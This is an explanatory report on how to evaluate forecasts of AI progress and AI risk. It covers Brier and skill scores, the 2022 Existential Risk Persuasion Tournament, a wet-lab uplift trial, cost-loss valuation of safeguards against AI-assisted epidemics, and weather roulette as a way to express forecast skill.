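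The problem is worse for rarer events. If 38 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 68% chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who gave every event 0% gets a perfect score. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% has an expected Brier score only 0.00008 worse per question than one who says 1%, a difference too small to detect in any realistic record.

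Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contains an example of a score that depends on one question. Its survey asked 421 respondents, mostly followers of the AI Digest newsletter, whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in four areas during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The fourth question, on persuasion, had a median of 40% and never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. A "no" would have improved the score to 0.23, better than always answering 50%, and a "yes" would have worsened it to 0.28. A skill score against the base rate can't be calculated here because all three events happened, so the reference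 forecast would be 100% with a Brier score of zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

Disputes about outcomes add more noise. A blog post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored experts' forecasts of AI milestones from a 2016 survey. When its author reconsidered whether AI had reached two of the milestones, the experts' Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. That change of 0.02 is twice A's lead over the reference.

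Even contests with many questions can be inconclusive. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the quarterly results of contests between Metaculus professionals and bots. In the last quarter of 2024, the professionals led by 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a lead of 18.8 to a deficit of 1. That quarter alone doesn't establish that they were better, though their lead was statistically significant in the quarters before and after it.

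### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of AI forecasts that is at least a few years old is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast AI, climate, nuclear and biological risks. Participants also had to argue with one another, because the institute wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

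The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three are scores on standard sets of test questions, called benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

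| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A Brier score computed from this table would be misleading, because every event in it happened and a forecaster who said 100% to everything would get a perfect score. A fair score needs a list of events chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. The table is still strong evidence that the forecasters were too cautious. If the four events were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. The events are related, since faster general AI progress makes each of them more likely, but the chance of all four still could not exceed the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%.

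The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The experts were clearly more accurate on the four AI results, but those results are related and too few to show that the experts would keep this advantage. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

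Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple references, an algorithm that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. One reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, where "no change" is hard to beat. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably beat the no-change algorithm, though the evidence is weak. It didn't beat the trend algorithm, so a ministry that buys a panel's median forecast should ask to see the trend forecast next to it.

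### Early results from the expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started in 2025, and many of its questions run to 2030 or beyond, so the evidence on its accuracy is mostly interim comparisons. Those comparisons agree with the tournament results. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

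In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

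Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Less than a year later, in September, AI solved one by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Todd, a panel member, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054.

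Interim comparisons exaggerate underestimation. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low as early as May, if AI has already passed it, but nobody can be sure that it was too high until the year is over. Even if half of a panel's forecasts were too high and half too low, every error found early would be an underestimate. The same applies to "by 2040" questions, which can resolve "yes" in any year but "no" only at the end.

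The survey of AI Digest readers avoids this bias, because all its questions ran to the end of 2025. Its results were more mixed:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
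| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. Their benchmark forecasts were much closer than those in the tournament, and one was too high. The panel's underestimates are too large to be due to the timing bias alone, but officials shouldn't assume that every forecast about AI is too low. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

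### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about whether AI would help beginners with laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 novices for an eight-week trial, gave them the necessary materials and very little instruction, and asked them to do tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by inserting DNA into cells. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models available in the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

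Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
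| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages match 5 people out of 76 and 4 out of 77, so chance could easily explain the small difference between them, but it is an unlikely explanation for the forecasters' error. If the true success rate with language models had been 16%, as the median superforecaster expected, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes less than once in 200 trials.

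The superforecasters came closest, which suggests that practice at forecasting helps more than knowledge of virology in predicting the result of a trial, but the evidence for that ranking is thin. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and superforecasters had the lowest median in only about three-quarters of random resamples of the data. Parry and colleagues also ranked individual forecasters on 12 questions with known answers. They used a score designed for forecasts of quantities, since the Brier score applies to events that either happen or don't. That ranking has the problem of related questions, because a forecaster who misjudges how much novices can do will get several of them wrong together.

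A ministry worried about biological attacks would learn more from this trial than from the benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated AI's scores on tests and overestimated what novices could do with it in a laboratory, so correcting for the error on one kind of question can make forecasts of the other kind worse. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, not much lower than the median forecaster's 0.3%.

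Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and predicted the results of a repeat with newer models. The median forecast for the group with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, that range is about one person wide, so a repeat of the same size could show that all of these forecasts were wrong but not which was closest.

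## Estimating value with the cost-loss model

The cost-loss model estimates how much money forecasts would save a particular user, whereas a skill score doesn't depend on who uses them. The meteorologist Anders Ångström wrote about the idea in 1922, and weather services still use it. The model explains how forecasts from forecaster A, whose skill score is only 0.11, can be worth a lot to one official and nothing to another.

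Suppose an official faces one harmful event. Protection costs C and, in the simplest version of the model, prevents the whole loss, L. The official's expenses are:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Official protects | C | C |
| Official doesn't protect | L | 0 |

Protecting costs C whether or not the event happens, while not protecting costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event and L is the loss it would cause. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. The health ministry that can buy $4 million of backup against a $100 million loss has a ratio of 0.04, so it should buy the backup if the probability of an attack is above 4%. An official who waits until an attack is more likely than not is acting as though protection cost half the loss.

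### Relative economic value

The savings from a forecast depend on what the official would have done without it. An official who knows only the base rate, s, has two sensible policies, which are to protect every time, at a cost of C, or never to protect, at an average cost of sL. The cheaper policy costs min(C, sL) on average. Someone with perfect foresight would protect only when the event was coming, at an average cost of sC.

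An official who follows a real forecast pays C for every alarm, true or false, and L for every event that the forecast missed. If hits are a share a of all cases, false alarms a share b and misses a share c, the average expense is (a + b)C + cL. Relative economic value compares the three expenses:

V = (expense with base rate − expense with forecast) / (expense with base rate − expense with perfect foresight)

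A value of 1 means the forecast was as good as perfect foresight, and 0 means it was no better than knowing the base rate. A negative value means the official would have done better to ignore the forecast.

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson, a scientist at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, rewrites V using the hit rate H (the share of events the user protected against) and the false alarm rate F (the share of non-events in which the user protected for nothing). With α standing for C/L:

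V = [min(α, s) − F(1 − s)α + Hs(1 − α) − s] / [min(α, s) − sα]

H and F describe the forecasts, s describes the event and α describes the user. L appears only in α, so V is a share and does not show how much money is at stake.

V is highest, at H − F, for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Always protecting and never protecting cost that user the same, so the base rate gives no guidance and any real information is useful.

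### Rain and the value curve

Plotting V against the cost-loss ratio gives a value curve. Richardson's example uses forecasts made five days ahead of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. The forecasts cover the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. It had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6.

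A yes-or-no forecast has value only for ratios between the chance of the event after a "no" and its chance after a "yes", which sets the two ends of that range. If rain falls on about a fifth of "no" days, protecting every day is cheaper for a user with a ratio of 0.1, who should skip protection only when the chance of rain is below 10%. If rain follows a "yes" only about 60% of the time, a user with a ratio of 0.7 shouldn't pay for protection even after a "yes".

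Richardson then used probabilities from an ensemble of many model runs. When all users took protective action at the same probability, whether 20%, 50% or 80%, the forecasts helped only some of them. When each user acted at a probability equal to their own cost-loss ratio, they all gained more than from the single forecast, and the forecasts helped a much wider range of users. An AI safety institute that issues only a "high risk" label sets one threshold for everybody, so the label will be of little use to people whose ratios are far from that threshold.

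Probabilities help more as forecasts look further ahead. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather agency NOAA, compares one high-resolution forecast with probabilities from 14 coarser runs that together need similar computing power. One day ahead, most users did better with the 14 runs, but those whose potential loss was two to five times their cost of protection did not. From three days ahead, every user did better with the 14 runs. AI risk forecasts look years ahead at events that are harder to predict than pressure patterns, so a single yes or no would probably leave out even more of what the forecasters know.

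Researchers have also used the method for forecasts of things other than rain. *GenCast* (2023) uses relative economic value to judge an AI weather model, and plots it over a range of cost-loss ratios because users' ratios differ so much. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) applies a similar score to forecasts of the peak severity of a flu season, and compares them with acting on historical frequencies. Most of the models had positive value for some range of ratios, so a health department would need to know its own ratio before choosing a model.

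### Forecaster A and three officials

A gave a 30% chance of a serious AI incident to 20 sector-months, 6 of which had one, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 did. Suppose an incident costs $10 million and each of three officials has a measure that would prevent it. A reporting duty costs $0.2 million per sector-month, extra inspections cost $1 million, and halting deployment of the AI systems costs $5 million. Over the 100 sector-months, their expenses are:

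| Measure | C/L | With base rate only | With A's forecasts | With perfect foresight | Value of A's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.02 | $20m (always act) | $20m | $2m | 0 |
| Extra inspections | 0.10 | $100m (either policy) | $60m | $10m | 0.44 |
| Halting deployment | 0.50 | $100m (never act) | $100m | $50m | 0 |

The official with the reporting duty should impose it every month, because even A's lower forecast of 5% is above 2%. The official who can halt deployment should never do so, because A's forecasts never exceed 50%. A changes only the inspections official's decisions. Inspecting in the 20 months at 30% costs $20 million, and the four incidents in other months cost $40 million, for a total of $60 million. This saves $40 million of a possible $90 million, a ratio of 0.44. The ratio equals H − F, since A gave warnings in 6 of the 10 months with incidents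 and in 14 of the 90 months without.

The inspections official still spends $50 million more than someone with perfect foresight would. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) calls this gap economic regret and shows how to split it between misses and false alarms. Each miss costs L − C, because the official would have paid C for protection even with a perfect forecast, and each false alarm costs C. A's four misses account for $36 million and the 14 false alarms for $14 million. If A could reduce only one type of error, the official should ask for fewer misses.

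Other officials would fall elsewhere on A's value curve:

| C/L | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A's forecasts | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |

A's Brier skill score is 0.11. Richardson explains that this score equals the overall value of the forecasts to a hypothetical group of users who all face the same loss and whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Overall value here means the group's total saving divided by what perfect forecasts would have saved it. (A simple average of V over the same users would be 0.06.) The curve shows that A doesn't help users with ratios above 0.30, who make up most of this group and pull the score down.

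Cost-loss ratios are usually low in practice. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Users with low ratios are also the ones who benefit from forecasts of rare events. In Richardson's example of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time, the Brier skill score was only 0.06, yet the users who benefited most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. Serious AI incidents are also rare, and many precautions against them cost little compared with the harm.

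Users with low cost-loss ratios need forecasters who can tell small probabilities apart. In an idealised study of an event with a 1% base rate, Richardson found that these users could still gain from increasing the ensemble to several hundred runs, although the Brier skill score barely improves beyond 30 to 50 runs. Similarly, a panel that rounds its forecasts to the nearest 5% is too coarse for an official whose ratio is 0.01.

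### When a forecast does harm

The three officials got a value of zero or more because they acted at the right probabilities. If the official with the reporting duty imposed it only in the 20 months when the forecast was 30%, the duty would cost $4 million and four incidents would cost another $40 million. The total of $44 million is $24 million more than the cost of imposing the duty every month, which gives a value of −1.33. If the official deciding whether to halt deployment did so in the same 20 months, the total would be $140 million and the value −0.8.

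Miscalibrated forecasts can cause the same errors. Suppose A exaggerates, saying 60% and 1% instead of 30% and 5%. The inspections official makes the same decisions, because 60% is still above 10% and 1% is still below it, so the forecasts are still worth 0.44 to that official. The other two officials follow the rule and make the mistakes just described. They could avoid both by first correcting A's probabilities against the record.

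All these figures assume that officials know the base rate is 10%, but for AI incidents they often won't. Suppose an official with a $0.4 million measure (a ratio of 0.04) believes that incidents happen in only 3% of sector-months. Without forecasts, this official never acts and loses $100 million. With A's forecasts, which are always above 4%, the official acts every month and spends $40 million. A's value is 0.63 compared with what this official would have done without forecasts, but zero compared with what an official who knew the true base rate would have done, which is also to act every month. For a new kind of risk, a reliable base rate may be the most useful thing a forecaster can supply.

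A ministry deciding whether to buy forecasts should look at the saving as well as V. The inspections official saves $40 million over 100 sector-months, or $400,000 for each, and shouldn't pay more than that for A's forecasts. If an incident cost $10,000 and an inspection $1,000, V would still be 0.44, but the total saving would be $40,000. Chance affects V as much as it affects the skill score. If two of the six incidents in A's 30% months had happened in 5% months, V for the inspections official would have been 0.22 instead of 0.44.

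### Measures that only reduce the risk

Few policies prevent a harm completely. Suppose a measure averts a fraction r of the expected loss. The official's expected cost is pL without the measure and C + (1 − r)pL with it. The measure is worthwhile when C is less than rpL, so the break-even probability is C/(rL).

If the ministry's backup systems prevented only half the damage from an attack, the break-even probability would rise from 4% to 8%. If they prevented only 3% (r = 0.03), it would be 133%, so the backups wouldn't be worth buying even if an attack were certain. The break-even formula is the same whether a measure makes the harm smaller or less likely, because either way the expected loss falls by the fraction r. Richardson shows that the expression for V also holds, with C/(rL) in place of C/L.

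The p in this formula is the probability of the event if nobody adopts the measure. Forecasters who expect the government to act will give a lower number. An official who puts that number into the formula counts the measure's benefit before deciding whether to adopt it, and may conclude that the measure isn't needed.

### What safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics are worth

A measure is worth at most rpL, so its cost C should never exceed that amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) provides the probabilities for one important case. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

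The median expert gave a 0.3% chance, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

The researchers asked about safeguards under a different assumption, that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median expert's forecast was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies both kept their most advanced models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and if companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screened their customers and orders.

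The safeguards therefore lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, and r is 0.85/1.25, or 0.68. Subtracting 0.4% from the better-known 1.5% would mix two scenarios and overstate the effect by almost 30%. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the safeguards would save 0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 lives a year on average.

Putting a dollar value on this requires a value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this as the current figure for analysts to use in valuing the deaths that regulations and investments prevent. At that value, the safeguards are worth at most 850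 × $14.2 million, or about $12 billion a year.

Both of the inputs are debatable. The deaths are a minimum, since the question was about epidemics that kill more than 100,000. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses about 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic that a lone attacker starts, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. He values a life at $8.75 million, following US government practice, but lists alternatives for a global population that go down to $1.3 million. The most the safeguards are worth per year is then:

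| Deaths per epidemic | Lives saved a year | At $1.3m per life | At $8.75m | At $14.2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 850 | $1.1bn | $7.4bn | $12.1bn |
| 2.5 million | 21,250 | $28bn | $186bn | $302bn |

The largest figure is more than 250 times the smallest, but that may not matter to the decision. Safeguards that cost $500 million a year are worthwhile in every cell. Safeguards that cost $20 billion are worthwhile in every cell of the bottom row and in none of the top row. To decide on those, the official would need to determine how deadly such an epidemic would be, but not the value of a life.

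The number of deaths should be an average, and rare but enormous epidemics can dominate that average. If nine epidemics in ten killed 100,000 people and the tenth killed 10 million, the average would be 1.09 million, almost eleven times the typical death toll.

Righetti's own model gives a rough check. He supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The median result of his simulations is 12,000 extra deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, or roughly $50 billion at the same value of life. These figures are within the range in the table, but the reviewers saw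 Righetti's estimates first and may have stayed close to them. His 90% range for total deaths in the AI scenario is wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

The $12 billion applies only if AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The Active Site trial found no advantage for novices with language models, and when Parry and colleagues showed this result to 65 forecasters, the median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of the 65 didn't change their forecasts. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of the novices with language models succeeded and 5% of the others did. Given that result, their median forecast was 0.7%, up from 0.3%. Even safeguards that removed that whole increase would save only about 400 lives a year, worth $5.7 billion, assuming 100,000 deaths per epidemic.

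If language models still give novices no advantage, restricting the models would do very little to reduce risk this year, though DNA screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. But a government that relies on the trial is assuming that newer models are no more helpful in a laboratory than the ones it tested.

### Risk aversion

Acting when the forecast probability exceeds C/L minimises average expense over many decisions, which suits an agency that makes hundreds of small ones. A ministry that couldn't recover from a $100 million loss may reasonably want to protect itself at probabilities below 4%.

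Richardson replies by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding, scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The official imagines choosing between paying for protection and a gamble that ends in either the worst outcome or the best. The action threshold is the probability of the worst outcome at which the official finds the two equally good. If the health ministry's threshold is 2%, it is treating the $100 million loss as 50 times as bad as paying $4 million, although the loss is only 25 times as large. All the formulas for V still hold with this threshold in place of C/L.

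An official who picks the threshold for acting after seeing the forecast can justify any decision, so officials should choose it beforehand, as they do for evacuations near some volcanoes.

Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, object that relative economic value covers only yes-or-no decisions by risk-neutral users. They work on river flow, where a reservoir manager must decide how much water to release, and they propose a measure that lets users define the options, the damages and their own attitude to risk. Its results can be interpreted in the same way as V, but users have to specify much more than a single ratio.

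### Choosing among several measures

Officials usually have more than two options, and comparing each one with doing nothing gives wrong answers. Suppose an AI incident would cost $20 million, and the three measures now avert different shares of it. If the chance of an incident is 30%, the expected costs are:

| Option | Cost of the measure | Share of loss averted | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
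| Do nothing | $0 | 0% | $6.0m |
| Reporting duty | $0.2m | 20% | $5.0m |
| Extra inspections | $1m | 60% | $3.4m |
| Halt deployment | $5m | 100% | $5.0m |

Each measure should be compared with the next cheaper option, dividing the extra cost by the extra loss averted. The result is the probability above which the extra cost is worthwhile. This threshold is 5% for the reporting duty, 10% for inspections and 50% for halting deployment, which costs $4 million more than inspections and averts another $8 million in losses. A halt would pass a simple cost-loss test here because it beats doing nothing at any probability above 25%, but that test ignores inspections, which are much cheaper and avert most of the loss.

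A government can have several thresholds for action and still use a single forecast. Warnings with several levels, such as yellow, amber and red, work this way. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* scores them as if the user took one more protective step at each level.

### Costs that fall on other people

The break-even probability depends on whose costs and losses go into the model. Suppose an AI company can adopt the biological safeguards for $200 million a year, and that an epidemic killing 100,000 people is a loss of $1.42 trillion. For society, the break-even probability is $200 million divided by 0.68 × $1.42 trillion, or about 0.02%. If the company would bear only 1% of the loss, through lawsuits and lost business, its own break-even probability is about 2%. At a risk of 1.25%, the safeguards are well worth the money for society but not for the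 company, even if everyone agrees on the forecast. Liability or regulation could close that gap, but a more accurate forecast won't.

Regulators can also err by halting deployment too readily. A halt may cost an agency nothing while costing hospitals and their patients a great deal, so an agency that counted only its own budget would halt every deployment. It should count the costs to others, as well as the trust it loses through false alarms, which make people slower to act on the next warning.

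The estimate also depends on whether officials count lives saved in other countries. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If an epidemic killed people evenly across the world, about 34 of the 850 lives saved each year would be American. A US official who counted only those lives would value the safeguards at about $0.5 billion a year instead of $12 billion. A group of countries that shared the cost could justify spending far more than any one of them could alone.

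### Losses without a price

Some losses have no agreed price, such as public fear or the exposure of medical records. The official can still use the model to calculate how large the loss would have to be for the measure to be worthwhile, which is C/(rp). For biological safeguards that cost $20 billion a year, that loss is about $2.35 trillion per epidemic, or about 166,000 deaths at $14.2 million per life. The official then only has to judge whether the average epidemic of this kind would kill more people than that.

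## Expressing skill as betting returns

Weather roulette expresses a forecaster's record as a return on money and, unlike the cost-loss model, leaves out the official's costs. Hagedorn and Smith (2009), in *Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with weather roulette*, presented it as a way to explain skill to non-experts who would find little meaning in "bits of information".

### How the game works

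The game compares two forecasts. The house sets its odds from one of them, usually the reference forecast. For each unit staked on the winning outcome, it pays one divided by the probability it gave that outcome, so a 10% chance pays 10 units and a 90% chance pays 1.11. The player spreads all their capital over the possible outcomes in proportion to the other forecast's probabilities. They collect on the outcome that happens, lose the rest of their stakes, and bet everything again in the next round.

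The player can stake all their capital each round without losing it all, because they bet on every outcome. A player who agreed with the house would put 10% on an incident and 90% on no incident, and would get back exactly what they staked either way. Each round multiplies the player's capital by their probability for what happened, divided by the house's probability for it.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) describes a player who bets each day, at even odds from the house, on whether the temperature at London's Heathrow airport will be above or below the seasonal average. With forecasts made up to three days ahead, the player can expect to gain about 29% per bet. Nine days ahead, the forecasts are no better than the seasonal average, and the expected gain disappears.

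### The link to the log score

The betting return is another way to express the log score. A forecaster's log score for an event, which meteorologists also call ignorance, is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, so a forecaster who gave 50% to what happened scores 1 bit and one who gave 25% scores 2 bits.

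Suppose the player gave probability f to the outcome that happened, and the house gave it g. The player's capital is multiplied by f/g, and the logarithm of f/g is log f − log g. That is the house's log score minus the player's. Over many rounds the multipliers multiply, so their logarithms add, and the average growth is:

Growth in bits per round = house's average log score − player's average log score

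The return per round is 2 to the power of the growth in bits, minus 1. At Heathrow the house's score was 1 bit and the forecasts' score was about 0.63 bits, so the growth was about 0.37 bits. Since 2^0.37 is about 1.29, the return was about 29% per round.

Suppose a player thinks the event has probability p and stakes a share w of their capital on it and the rest against it. Their expected growth is p log(w/g) + (1 − p) log((1 − w)/(1 − g)). The terms with g don't depend on w, so the house's odds don't affect the best stake. Expected growth is highest when p/w = (1 − p)/(1 − w), which means w = p. The player therefore maximizes long-run growth by staking the probability they believe, and the log score is proper for the same reason.

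### Forecaster A against the base rate

Forecaster A gave a 30% chance of a serious AI incident to 20 sector-months and 5% to the other 80. If the house sets odds from the 10% base rate, there are four possible multipliers:

| A's forecast | What happened | Multiplier | Rounds | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Incident | 0.30/0.10 = 3 | 6 | × 729 |
| 30% | No incident | 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 | 14 | × 0.030 |
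| 5% | Incident | 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 | 4 | × 0.0625 |
| 5% | No incident | 0.95/0.90 = 1.06 | 76 | × 61 |

Multiplying the four effects turns one unit into about 82 after 100 rounds, a return of 4.5% a round. The log scores give the same return, since the house averages 0.469 bits and A averages 0.405, and 2 to the power of the difference is 1.045. Much of A's gain comes from the 76 quiet months in which A rightly gave a lower risk than the house.

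The final sum depends heavily on the house's forecast:

| House's odds | One unit becomes | Return per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3% every month (rate from two years earlier) | about 16,500 | 10.2% |
| 10% every month (rate over the whole record) | 82 | 4.5% |
| 5% for eight months, then 30% (if A's warnings only followed the rise in reporting) | 1 | 0% |

A weak reference makes the forecaster look better, as it does with the skill score, so an official who sees a return should ask how the house set its odds.

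Luck matters as much. If two of the six incidents in A's 30% months had fallen in 5% months instead, one unit would have become 1.24. If two more incidents had fallen in 30% months instead of 5% months, one unit would have become about 5,450.

### The wind-energy app

The best-documented use of the game outside weather services is a mobile app for wind-energy companies. Terrado, Lledó and colleagues describe in *The Weather Roulette* (2019) how they built it at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Wind companies traditionally plan from past wind records, and the researchers wanted them to consider seasonal climate predictions too.

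A player picks a place on a map and sees how skilful the predictions have been there. The player then bets using either the seasonal prediction or the historical record, for one winter or for all 33 winters from 1981 to 2013. The possible outcomes are below-normal, normal and above-normal wind. Each has a historical probability of one third, so the correct outcome pays three times the amount bet on it, and betting on the historical record always returns exactly the total stake.

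The researchers ran the game at 2,023 sites with wind turbines. The predictions had positive skill at 473 of them (23%), as measured by the ranked probability skill score, which extends the Brier skill score to ordered categories. At one site in the southern United States, the return averaged 40% a winter, which would have turned €10 into about €660,000. At a site in Greece, the player would have lost almost everything. Even at the good sites, the player lost money in some winters.

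Skill scores between 0 and 0.15 were not statistically significant. The player made money at some sites with scores in this range and lost money at others, and Terrado and colleagues rightly conclude that a forecast can benefit its user without having statistically significant skill. But with 2,023 sites, some will look good by luck, and a company can't tell from a score of 0.05 whether its own site is one of them.

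The researchers argue that expressing skill as an interest rate helps communication because companies understand interest rates but not skill scores. Playing the betting game for one year and then for all 33 also shows that it is hard to judge a forecaster from a single forecast. The researchers think users are unlikely to continue after two losing years in a row unless they understand the long-term gain. The researchers also found that many users want a probability above 50% before they trust a forecast, but the most likely category had a probability that high only 23% of the time.

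### Whether the game improves understanding

Terrado and colleagues did not test any of this on players, leaving before-and-after tests of players' understanding to future work. No published trial appears to have compared weather roulette with an ordinary skill score.

There is better evidence that the game is popular. LSE's *Improving weather forecasts to avert disruptions, damage and disaster* reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has taught the game in a training course since 2010, and that the World Meteorological Organization recommends it in guidance for its members. By 2014, 150 trainers from seven countries had learned to use it. This shows that forecasters like the game, but not that a minister who hears "4.5% a round" will make a better decision.

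The closest trials tested betting on climate events. In *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming*, Cerf, Matz and MacIver (2023) surveyed 143 Americans, who either accepted or denied global warming, before and after a period in which about half of them could bet $20. Betting did not change their average concern, though people who won their bets became more concerned. In a larger study, participants bet for 35 days on either climate events or sports and entertainment. The climate group ended up slightly more concerned, slightly more supportive of action and more knowledgeable, but betting explained only 1% to 7% of the variation in their answers. The analysis excluded about a third of the recruits for betting too little, so those who remained may have been the most interested. These results suggest that betting on a subject teaches people a little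 about it, which is different from learning to judge a forecaster.

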